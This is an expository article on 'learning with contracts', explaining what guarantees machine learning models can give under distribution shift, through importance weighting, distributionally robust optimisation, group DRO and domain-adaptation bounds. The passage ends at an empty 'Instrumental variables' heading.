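# Learning with contracts: what a machine learning system can promise when test data differ from training data

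## What a contract is, and what ordinary machine learning promises

In machine learning, a computer fits a model to examples, replacing rules that a programmer would otherwise write. Engineers usually judge the model by its error rate on examples held out from the fitting. That error rate applies in actual use only if the data in use resemble the held-out examples, and often they do not. Learning with contracts approaches this problem by having the designers of a learned system write a contract, which consists of an assumption about the conditions of use and a guarantee that the system meets whenever the assumption is true. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long written contracts between the parts of a program.

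### Contracts in software

A routine that sorts a list, for example, has a precondition that the caller must ensure and a postcondition that the routine must ensure. The precondition is that any two items on the list have a definite order. The postcondition is that the routine returns the same items in that order. A programmer who meets the precondition can count on the postcondition for any list without reading the routine's code.

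Bertrand Meyer, who built the programming language Eiffel around such pairs, called the method design by contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with the example of a Paris courier. The client must provide a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. The courier has no obligation if the package is too heavy, but may not add conditions that are not in the contract. Similarly, a routine that adds a node to a tree has the precondition that the new node exists, and the postcondition that the node is attached to the correct parent and that the parent has one more child than before.

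If the precondition fails, the routine may do anything. A broken precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. A computer can check both conditions while the program runs, because each is a true-or-false expression about a single call. Eiffel's development tools check preconditions by default.

In *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015), Léon Bottou, then a machine learning researcher at Facebook, first explains why engineers want specifications. An engineer can choose a standard screw by its size and strength without thinking about the alloy. This lets people build cars of about 30,000 parts and aeroplanes of about 3 million. Software is closer to pure logic and grows larger still. The Debian operating system, for example, has some 400 million lines of code. When a part behaves in ways that its specification omits, the designers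 have to look inside it, which limits how complex a thing they can build. Bottou then uses sorting to show what learned components lack.

Bottou's learned component is an imaginary product that "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors". The error rate describes one particular set of test pictures, not a random chance of error on each picture, and the guarantee is lost once the distribution of images changes. Suppose a programmer uses both components in a way their makers never imagined. The sorting routine still sorts the data, but the object recogniser gets pictures unlike the test set and outputs nonsense, so the program fails. Bottou adds that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help. The programmer cannot write a recogniser by hand either, because, according to Bottou, tasks of this kind have no mathematical specification to start from.

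### Training and test distributions

We need some notation to state the recogniser's contract exactly. Each example consists of an input x, such as a picture, and a correct output y, such as the name of the object in it. Training examples come from a probability distribution p0, called the training distribution. The data met in use come from the test distribution, p*. Despite its name, the held-out "test set" on which engineers measure error normally comes from p0.

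The risk of a model f on a distribution p is its expected loss there:

R(p) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows p.

The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. If it equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Distribution shift is any difference between p0 and p*. In the special case of covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so p*(x) differs from p0(x), but the probability of each output given the input stays the same, so p*(y|x) = p0(y|x). Suppose the recogniser errs on 0.5% of daytime pictures and 5.5% of night pictures, and daytime pictures make up 90% of p0. Its risk on p0 is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. A customer then uses the recogniser with a street camera that takes 60% of its pictures at night, but the pictures are otherwise like those in p0. The risk is now 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 3.5%, although the model and the right answer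 for each picture are unchanged. If the customer also counted vans as cars, which the training labels did not, some right answers would change and this would no longer be covariate shift.

### The implicit contract

Ordinary machine learning has a contract that its users seldom see stated. It assumes that the test distribution p* is the same as the training distribution p0, and it guarantees low risk on p*.

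Designers can put a number on this guarantee, provided they draw the held-out examples independently from p0 and use them neither to fit the model nor to choose between models. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. With R̂ as the error rate on the held-out set, it gives

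P(|R̂ − R(p0)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 10,000 that is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if the recogniser errs on 1% of 10,000 held-out pictures, its true error rate on p0 is below about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. The bound is loose when errors are rare, because it has to hold for any error rate; an exact binomial interval for the same count runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. This is a good contract on its own terms, because it requires no knowledge of the shape of p0 or of how the model works inside.

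None of this is guaranteed once p* differs from p0. The inequality does not involve p*, and a larger held-out set from p0 only makes the estimate of R(p0) more precise. Even under covariate shift, the error rate can reach 100%. The pictures that the recogniser gets wrong make up about 1% of p0, but a customer's pictures might all be of that kind. The recogniser would then get every one of them wrong, and the figure on the box would still be true of p0.

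In their 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Dario Amodei and colleagues called this implicit contract "extremely brittle". They considered this the most important way in which machine learning systems lack a well-defined contract, and objected that its condition rarely holds in practice and is hard to check. The analogy with software is weakest on this second point. Meyer's preconditions concern a single call, so the caller can test them before making it. Whether p* = p0 depends on the whole population of inputs, so a single picture can seldom settle it. Under Meyer's rule, the street-camera customer is at fault for breaking the precondition, even though the customer had no simple way to test it.

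The system can also fail without giving any warning. Amodei and colleagues describe a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does very badly on noisy speech, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of these researchers had seen this happen in their own work. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody passes the case to a doctor.

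### Stronger and weaker contracts

Meyer's article also gives a rule for comparing contracts. In object-oriented programs, one routine can replace another without the caller's knowledge. Meyer allows the replacement to weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition. He forbids the reverse, because a caller relying on the original contract could then violate the new precondition or get less than it was guaranteed. The same rule applies to learned systems. One contract is stronger than another if it assumes less and guarantees at least as much, or if it assumes the same and guarantees more.

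Many pairs of contracts have no order under this rule. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that p0 and p* give to the same event, a quantity that statisticians call the total variation distance. For any loss between 0 and 1, R(p*) is at most R(p0) + d. The recogniser with 1% errors on 10,000 pictures therefore supports at least two contracts at 95% confidence:

| Assumption | Guarantee |
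|---|---|
| d = 0, so that p* = p0 | error rate on p* below 2.4% |
| d is at most 0.05 | error rate on p* below 7.4% |

The contract in the lower row assumes less and guarantees less, so neither contract is stronger than the other, and a buyer has to decide which is worth more. A contract that assumed only that d is at most 0.05 and still guaranteed 2.4% would be stronger than both, but justifying it would take more than the held-out test. In much of the research on distribution shift, designers similarly accept a weaker guarantee so that they can make a weaker assumption.

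The rule also resolves a conflict in terminology. Amodei and colleagues want systems that perform well under "weaker contracts that are easier to reason about", by which they mean weaker assumptions. A system that keeps its guarantee under a weaker assumption has a stronger contract in Meyer's sense. Bottou uses "weak contracts" to complain that a trained model guarantees too little to the programmer who relies on it, and he calls the remedy "ML with stronger contracts". They all want stronger contracts in that sense. It is safer to call an assumption or a guarantee weak, and to keep "stronger" for comparing whole contracts.

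### How the idea reached machine learning

The background to both papers was the work of maintaining machine learning systems. In *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), engineers at Google, argued that these systems build up technical debt remarkably easily. Technical debt is a software engineering metaphor for the later work created by doing something quickly now. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) published a longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

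Sculley and colleagues' central point is close to Bottou's. Software stays maintainable when strict boundaries separate its parts, but those boundaries erode with machine learning, because engineers use it in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour without outside data. They sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input shifts, the weight that the model gives to all the others may shift too. In one of their cases, a small correction is enough to breach the implicit contract. A model takes a slightly miscalibrated signal from another team as input and adapts to the miscalibration in training. When the other team later corrects the signal, the model gets worse, because the correction has moved p* away from p0. They also describe undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who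 maintain it, who therefore cannot knowingly honour a contract with those systems.

Bottou gave his talk as a keynote at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning. Besides trained models, he discussed learning algorithms that keep retraining inside a larger system, which can itself cause the shift between training and test data. His first example is a website that models the chance of a click as the product of two factors, one for the position on the page and one for the item. The model uses the same position factors in every context, but the true factors vary. In one context, they are 0.6 for the top position and 0.4 for the second.

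Suppose the model has learned position factors of 0.7 and 0.3, and the two items have true appeal of 0.12 and 0.10. With the better item on top, the click rates are 0.072 and 0.040. The model divides these by its position factors, estimates the items' appeal at 0.103 and 0.133, and so swaps them. The better item now has a click rate of 0.048 in second position, so the model estimates its appeal at 0.16, and the next retraining puts it back on top. If each retraining uses only the latest clicks, the items keep swapping indefinitely. This happens even though users have not changed, because each model alters the data from which the next one learns.

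In the other example, one team chooses what to recommend and deliberately shows a few random items to find out whether people like them. A second team sets font sizes, and its model learns that those random items are mostly poor and prints them small. The first team then sees that random items attract few clicks, concludes that there is little left to discover, and explores less. Each team's method would be sensible if the other team's module did not affect its data.

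Amodei and colleagues took up the analogy a year later, citing the 2014 paper on technical debt, Bottou's talk and a 2015 talk by the computer scientist Percy Liang. They assume that designers have plenty of labelled data from p0 and few or no labels from p*. They want the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. The second aim allows weaker guarantees, since a system could meet it while giving poor answers. They also named some ways to get better contracts. Partially specified models require p0 and p* to match only in the respects that the model specifies. Reachability analysis requires that a known cautious policy can always reach a safe region, and model repair alters a trained model so that stated safety properties hold.

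By January 2017 the idea had its own entry in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue by Richard Mallah. He placed "ML with Contracts" under robustness to distributional shift and described it in two sentences. He proposed machine learning systems that "satisfy a well-defined contract on their behavior", as in software design, to reduce ambiguity at design time, and referred readers to work on verified components. He did not specify what such a contract should assume or guarantee.

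Some later work still uses "contract" in its older sense. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied posts on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow about four much-discussed machine learning libraries, to learn which contracts would help users catch mistakes early. These contracts help a programmer call a library's functions correctly, but a model built with correct calls can still fail on new data.

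### Candidate guarantees

Researchers have proposed several guarantees for the learned model itself to replace the implicit one. The list below orders them from strongest to weakest, based on how much the user still receives. The order is loose because guarantees of different kinds can seldom be strictly compared under Meyer's rule.

1. The model has low risk on p* as well as on p0. Some versions assume that only part of the distribution stays the same.
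2. The model may do badly on p*, but its designers get an honest estimate of how badly, without needing labels from p*.
3. The model gives a correct answer or none. It may abstain often.
4. The system can always reach a safe state, whatever the quality of its predictions.
5. The trained model has certain stated properties, for example that its output stays within a given range, and its designers guarantee nothing else about its answers.

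## Promising good performance on both training and test distributions

The first guarantee on the list, and the one most users would choose, is low risk on both p0 and any p* within stated limits. A programmer could rely on such a model much as Bottou's engineer relies on a standard screw, as long as the conditions of use stay within those limits.

Weaker guarantees can leave a user without a working system. A speaker with a minority accent who knows that a speech recogniser gets 30% of their words wrong still cannot dictate a letter with it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cite such accents as a reason to want good performance across a whole population. They add that designers usually do not know the shifted distribution before the model is in use. Designers therefore cannot collect data from it to adapt the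 model, and any protection has to be in place before deployment.

To write this as a contract, designers name an uncertainty set U, the family of test distributions that the contract covers. The worst-case risk of a model f is its largest risk on any member of that family:

R_U(f) = max R(p), over all p in U.

The contract assumes that the test distribution p* belongs to the family U and guarantees that the risk R(p*) is at most the worst-case risk R_U(f). In a grant proposal on the Future of Life Institute's website, researchers planned to train models by minimax optimisation, which picks the model with the smallest worst-case risk. They wanted models suitable for any test distribution within a "safe" family.

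That family cannot include every distribution. For any picture, p* could always produce that picture with a label other than the model's answer, which would make the model's error rate 100%. Every model that gives one definite answer per picture has such a distribution, so if U contains them all, every such model has the same worst-case risk and training cannot lower it. Assuming covariate shift does not help much, since the error rate can still reach 100%. Designers therefore have to exclude some distributions, and the contract's assumption is that p* is not one of them.

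### Limiting how common an input can become

The simplest useful assumption is that the shift is a covariate shift and that no input is more than K times as likely under p* as under p0. Let r(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. Then

R(p*) = Σ p*(x) r(x) ≤ K Σ p0(x) r(x) = K R(p0).

The risk on p* is at most K times the risk on p0. If K = 20, a recogniser with a 1% error rate on p0 has an error rate of at most 20% on p*. If K = 100, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because every model satisfies it.

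This bound is the best possible without a further assumption. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same limit in terms of subpopulations. With α = 1/K, the uncertainty set consists of all distributions that make up at least a share α of p0, and the worst-case risk is the average loss on the worst subpopulation of that size. For K = 20, this is the worst 5% of the data. If the recogniser is wrong on 1% of pictures under p0, that 5% contains all of its errors, so it gets one in five of those pictures wrong.

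The factor K also multiplies the uncertainty of the test. At K = 20, the recogniser's exact binomial limit of about 1.2% gives a guarantee of 24%, and the looser Hoeffding bound would give about 47%.

This contract complements the one based on total variation distance, where the risk grows by at most d. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) applies the additive rule to a method for stopping an optimisation solver early, and shows that if the method meets its target with probability 1 − α, it still does so with probability at least 1 − α − ρ after a shift of total variation distance ρ. An additive bound suits a small shift to entirely new inputs. If 5% of a customer's pictures are of a kind that never occurs in p0, no finite K covers them, but the error rate is still at most 6%. The K-fold bound is tighter for a customer who uses only one particular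 5% of p0. It is 20%, while the additive bound is 96% because d = 0.95.

### Importance weighting

The K-fold bound has to cover the worst shift within the limit. Designers who know more about p* can estimate the risk on it directly. Under covariate shift, they weight each example from p0 by w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x), the number of times likelier that its input is under p*. The average weighted loss then has the right expected value, since

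Σ p0(x) w(x) r(x) = Σ p*(x) r(x) = R(p*).

In the street-camera example, night pictures get a weight of 60/10 = 6 and daytime pictures get a weight of 40/90, or about 0.44. Weighting the held-out pictures this way gives an error rate of 3.5%, which matches the camera's true error rate. The designers need enough of the camera's pictures to estimate the weights, but they don't need labels for them. They can also train the model on the weighted examples. Both uses of the weights rely on covariate shift, which the designers cannot confirm from unlabelled pictures.

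The method needs more training examples as p0 and p* move apart, because a few examples with huge weights dominate the average. A common rule of thumb, which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives, is that the effective sample size is about n/E[w²], where the expectation is over p0. Suppose a single input feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and m in use. Then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and E[w²] = exp(m²). So 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 3,700 when the means differ by 1, about 183 when they differ by 2, and about 1 when they differ by 3. When they differ by 3, half of the test inputs lie above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training inputs do.

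This rule is somewhat too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over p*. For the normal distributions above, KL equals m²/2, so a difference of 3 requires about 90 examples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two answers differ because rare, very large weights dominate a second moment such as E[w²], while taking logarithms dampens them. It also notes that the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

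The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the divergence on either measure. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives a matching sample size for rare events. The problem is much worse for high-dimensional data because the divergences of independent features add up. If each of 100 features shifts by one standard deviation, KL is 50, and the threshold is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹ examples.

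Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give guarantees for a model's weighted error rate. If no weight exceeds K, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows K-fold, so with 10,000 examples and K = 20 it goes from 1.4 to 27 percentage points. Their sharper bound uses the mean squared weight, E[w²], which is at most K, and reduces the margin to about 11 points. They also trained classifiers on two-dimensional data whose spread differed between training and test. Weighting worked when the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread, but when it was 0.3 times, the weighted classifiers still had error rates near 50% after 5,000 examples. Both results fit the theory, since for normal distributions E[w²] is finite only if this ratio exceeds about 0.71.

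### Training against the whole uncertainty set

Designers with no data from p* can still train for the worst case by choosing the model that minimises R_U(f). This is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Duchi and Namkoong interpret it as importance weighting without a known target distribution. DRO gives more weight to the examples the current model handles worst, within the limits set by U.

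One much-studied uncertainty set is the chi-squared ball, which contains every distribution whose weights satisfy E[(w − 1)²] ≤ r for a chosen radius r. Its worst case has a simple form. Write μ for the mean loss on p0 and σ for its standard deviation. Because the weights average 1,

E[wℓ] = μ + E[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)] ≤ μ + √r σ.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the resulting bound as a theorem. Because of this bound, training against a chi-squared ball penalises models whose losses vary a lot. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) show in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* that the two sides of the bound are equal when the worst-case weights can increase linearly with the loss without any of them being negative.

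For the recogniser, μ is 1% and σ is about 10%, so a radius of 0.01 gives a worst case of 2%. A ball that includes every 20-fold shift has r = 19 and a worst case of 44%. This is more than twice the 20% that the K-fold bound gives, because the ball also includes distributions in which some pictures are over 40 times as common as in training.

"Robust" refers to two different promises here. In their 2016 paper, Duchi and Namkoong shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n, which protects against bad luck in drawing the training sample but still assumes that p* = p0. In their 2018 paper, they keep the radius fixed as n grows, and only that version covers a real shift. This protection requires more data. With chi-squared balls, the gap to the best achievable worst-case risk shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For one wider set in the same family, it shrinks only as n to the power −1/3, so halving the gap takes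 eight times as much data instead of four. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can do substantially better.

Robust training can also worsen average performance. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the true decision rule away from the one in the training data. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss when there was no rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest loss after large rotations. The theory doesn't specify how wide to make the set, and Duchi and Namkoong leave this as an open question. They suggest splitting the training data into dissimilar groups and picking the setting that does best on the worst group.

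A fixed radius also means that the contract gives no guarantee outside the set. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses an alternative called robust satisficing, in which the expected loss may exceed a chosen baseline by at most an amount proportional to the distance between p* and a reference distribution. This guarantee applies at every distance but weakens as the distance grows. The paper also gives bounds that depend on the actual shift, whereas earlier theory mostly covered either no shift or the worst shift in the set.

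All the sets that limit w exclude any distribution with inputs that p0 never produces. For example, a camera with a scratched lens may never take a picture that the old camera could have taken. Wasserstein distance handles this case by measuring how far the inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests contracts of this kind on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions of graded severity. The models output sets of possible labels that should contain the true one at a stated rate. A method with no allowance for shift missed its guarantee in every case. The most robust method kept its guarantee for all three corruptions at the two mildest levels, and every method got worse as the severity rose.

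### Naming the groups

Broad balls around p0 contain many distributions that nobody expects to meet. Designers can do better if they know roughly how the data will change. Suppose they can sort the training data into groups, such as day and night pictures, and they assume that p* is some mixture of the same groups in unknown proportions. The risk on a mixture is an average of the groups' risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group:

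R_U(f) = max over groups g of R(p_g).

The street camera shows how much this knowledge helps. The assumption in each row below is just wide enough to include that camera. The calculations treat the recogniser's error rates as exactly known: 0.5% by day, 5.5% by night and 1% on p0. The first three rows also assume covariate shift.

| Assumption about the camera's pictures | Guaranteed error rate |
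|---|---|
| 60% night pictures, 40% day pictures | 3.5% |
| any mixture of the same day and night pictures | 5.5% |
| no picture more than 6 times as likely as under p0 | 6% |
| within a chi-squared ball of radius 2.78 | 17.6% |
| total variation distance at most 0.5 | 51% |

Unlike the sixfold limit, the mixture assumption covers even a camera that works only at night. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a similar point about demographic change. A Kullback–Leibler ball wide enough to include a realistic change in the mix of groups also includes arbitrary corruption of the features and labels within each group. That corruption then determines the worst case, so the bound is uninformative about the change the designers cared about.

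Training for the worst group is called group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" tend to appear when the sentences contradict each other.

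The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

With the usual settings, group DRO at first achieved little outside Waterbirds. On that dataset, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group, which group DRO raised to 76.9%. On CelebA, both methods got 41.1% on the worst group, and on MultiNLI group DRO gained less than one point. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. The low worst-group accuracy appears only on new data, where the model generalises much worse for rare groups.

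Regularisation, which deliberately stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, changed the result. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, 88.3% in CelebA and 77.7% in MultiNLI. Ordinary training with early stopping reached 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0%, because a model that has to make some errors makes them where they add least to the average loss. A strong penalty on large model weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI. Even then, accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds fell 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Adding an allowance of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is tuned, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

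They then tuned each method separately and added a simpler rival, which samples every group equally often. The figures are average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

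Equal sampling gets most of the benefit on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI it is worse than ordinary training even for the worst group. Fixed group weights can fail in this way because neural networks have non-convex losses, for which there may be no set of group weights that leads to the most robust model.

These accuracies are good evidence for the method, but they are not yet a guarantee, which would require measuring accuracy on held-out data from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating accuracy for all four groups to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1,000 held-out examples per group, many times the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. The method also needs group labels during training. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that don't need these labels. In Just Train Twice, for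 example, designers first train a simple model and then give extra weight to the examples it got wrong. Such weights may help in practice, but they do not correspond to any stated p*, so the contract has no clear assumption.

### Measuring the shift from unlabelled data

Designers who have unlabelled inputs from p* can measure part of the shift instead of assuming a limit on it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound that uses such a measurement, for classifiers with two possible answers. It applies to every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers.

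The derivation needs two quantities. For any two classifiers in H, one can compare how often they disagree on inputs from p0 and on inputs from p*. Let D be the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. Let g be the classifier in H with the smallest total error on both distributions, and let λ be that total. Writing R₀ and R* for the error rates on p0 and p*, and P₀ and P* for the corresponding probabilities,

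R*(h) ≤ R*(g) + P*(h ≠ g)
≤ R*(g) + P₀(h ≠ g) + D
≤ R*(g) + R₀(h) + R₀(g) + D
= R₀(h) + D + λ.

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. The second uses the definition of D. The third holds because whenever h and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Designers can estimate R₀(h) from labelled training data. They can approximate D from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs; the better the classifier does, the larger D is. But λ includes R*(g), an error rate on p*, which nobody can compute without labels from p*. Suppose a recogniser separates cars from everything else and has a 1% error rate on p0. Vans appear in 8% of pictures, and the customer counts them as cars, but the training labels did not. The pictures are unchanged, so D = 0. Every classifier is wrong about each van under one of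 the two labellings, so λ is at least 8%. The bound is therefore at least 9%, but a designer looking only at R₀(h) and D would have expected 1%.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both distributions, so we cannot expect training on p0 to produce one. They consider a small λ the most relevant case for adaptation, but the designer has to take it on trust that λ is small.

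Estimating D also takes a lot of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound acquires a further term,

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class H is, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For v = 100 and m = 100,000, at 95% confidence, this comes to about 63 percentage points. Modern neural networks are far richer, so for them the bound is better as an explanation of what can go wrong than as a number to put in a contract.

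### What no learner can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for λ, even though it rules out the trouble with the vans. In their setting, a learner receives labelled examples from p0 and unlabelled inputs from p*. Covariate shift with only a small D or only a small λ is not enough. In both cases, for every learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling under which the learner's error rate on p* is at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

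Their construction for a small D uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points appear in training, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points appear in use. The classifiers in H can only split the line at a single point, so none can separate the two sets of inputs well, and D is tiny. The even points could be all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point appears in both training and use. The learner receives the same data either way, so it cannot determine which case it is in. Whatever it predicts, its error rates on the even points in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

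The theorems apply only when the learner has no labels from p* and the guarantee must hold for every labelling that the assumptions allow. They do not contradict the K-fold bound, because the test inputs in the construction never occur in training, so no finite K exists. Giving those inputs some tiny probability under p0 would make K finite but enormous. A designer who can defend K = 20 is therefore relying on an assumption that is absent from the theorems.

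Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also give two examples of importance weighting. In the first, weighting the training data to resemble p* cuts the error rate from 100% to almost zero. In the second, the labels in the test region are reversed, which violates the covariate shift assumption, and weighting raises the error rate from zero to almost 100%. The learner sees the same data in both examples, so it cannot use them to decide whether to weight.

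A few labels from p* are therefore very useful. With 1,000 labelled examples drawn at random from p*, a designer can measure a fixed model's error rate on p* to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, without assuming anything about how p* relates to p0.

### Training on several distributions

Engineers often pursue the same promise more directly, by collecting training data under many conditions. A team building a speech recogniser might record people with a range of accents in quiet rooms, cars and busy streets, hoping that a model that performs well in all these conditions will also perform well in new ones.

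Part of this hope is justified. If the model's error rate is at most 5% in each recorded condition, it is at most 5% on any mixture of those conditions, by the same reasoning as for groups. Checking only the average over the pooled recordings gives a much weaker guarantee. If a tenth of the recordings were made in cars and the average error rate is 1%, the error rate in cars could be as high as 10%, which is the K-fold bound with K = 10.

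Guarantees for conditions outside the mixture need a further assumption. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) combines models from several training distributions, giving each model more weight on inputs that are common in its own distribution. Earlier guarantees for such combinations applied when p* was a mixture of the training distributions. The paper extends them to any p*. The extended guarantee depends on how far p* is from such mixtures in Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

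A designer could instead assume that the conditions are a random sample, for example that the next city to install a street camera is drawn at random from the same population as the earlier ones. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, but n is the number of cities, not pictures. With 20 held-out cities, it bounds the average error rate over new cities only to within 30 percentage points, however many pictures each city supplies, and a single new city may be far worse than the average. Invariance methods also use data from several conditions, but look for relationships that stay the same across all of them.

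## Assuming only part of the distribution stays the same

A prediction rarely depends on everything about the data distribution. With a partially specified model, designers therefore require only the facts that matter to the prediction to hold for p*, and let the rest change by any amount. A contract based on an uncertainty set, such as a chi-squared ball, instead lets almost any aspect of the distribution change, but only by a limited amount.

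### One assumption about the noise

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a variant of linear regression:

y = w·x + v, where E[v|x] = 0.

Here x is a list of numerical inputs, w is a list of fixed coefficients (unrelated to the importance weights w(x)) and v is noise. The condition means that the noise averages to zero at every input. The noise can otherwise have any distribution, and it can vary more at some inputs than at others.

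For any coefficients b, the expected squared error is

E[(y − b·x)²] = E[((w − b)·x)²] + E[v²].

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero at every x. The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when b = w, so w is the best choice whatever the distribution of inputs. Designers can estimate w from p0 by least squares, provided the training inputs vary independently enough. If two inputs always rise and fall together in training, designers cannot estimate their coefficients separately.

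The contract assumes that the same equation holds on p*, with the same w and with E[v|x] = 0. It guarantees that no other rule has a lower expected squared error there. That error may still be large, since the noise on p* can be ten times what it was in training. To guarantee a maximum error, designers also have to assume a limit on E[v²].

In return, the contract covers inputs that are rare or absent in training. In the earlier example of a normally distributed input whose mean moves from 0 to 3, importance weighting reduced 10,000 training examples to an effective sample of about 1. If y is linear in that input and the noise has variance 1, the same 10,000 examples can be used to estimate the line's height at x = 3 with a standard error of √((1 + 9)/10,000), or about 0.03. This is possible because the linear form relates outputs at new inputs to outputs at familiar ones.

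The assumption that E[v|x] = 0, where v is the residual, is also the weak point. Suppose y = x² with no noise, and the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Least squares gives the line x − 1/6, which explains 94% of the variance in y and has a typical error of about 0.07. At x = 2.5 it predicts 2.33, but the true value is 6.25. The covariate shift assumption holds, since y = x² everywhere, but E[v|x] = 0 does not. The residual x² − x + 1/6 is uncorrelated with x over the training data, as least squares always ensures, but its conditional mean is 1/6 at both ends of the training range and −1/12 in the middle. The best line therefore depends on the range of inputs, and for inputs between 2 and 3 its slope is 5 instead of 1.

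### Moment conditions

The generalised method of moments, a standard tool in econometrics, makes explicit which facts a model relies on. The designer writes them as moment conditions, averages that should equal zero at the true coefficients. Least squares uses the conditions that the residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with each input. The assumption E[v|x] = 0 implies many more conditions, because the residual must then be uncorrelated with every function of x.

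With more conditions than unknown coefficients, a finite sample will seldom satisfy them all exactly. The method then chooses the b that minimises

ḡ(b)ᵀ W ḡ(b),

where ḡ(b) lists the sample averages and W is a matrix that gives more weight to the averages the data determine more precisely. It assumes the listed conditions and leaves the rest of the distribution open, including the shape of the noise.

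Surplus conditions also let a designer test the model. In the x² example, the designer could add the condition that E[x²v] = 0. The least-squares line is the only line that meets the first two conditions, but its value of E[x²v] is 1/180, so with enough data the test rejects the linear model. The test would not detect the problem if y followed a straight line from 0 to 1 and curved only beyond 1, where there are no training data.

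### Instrumental variables

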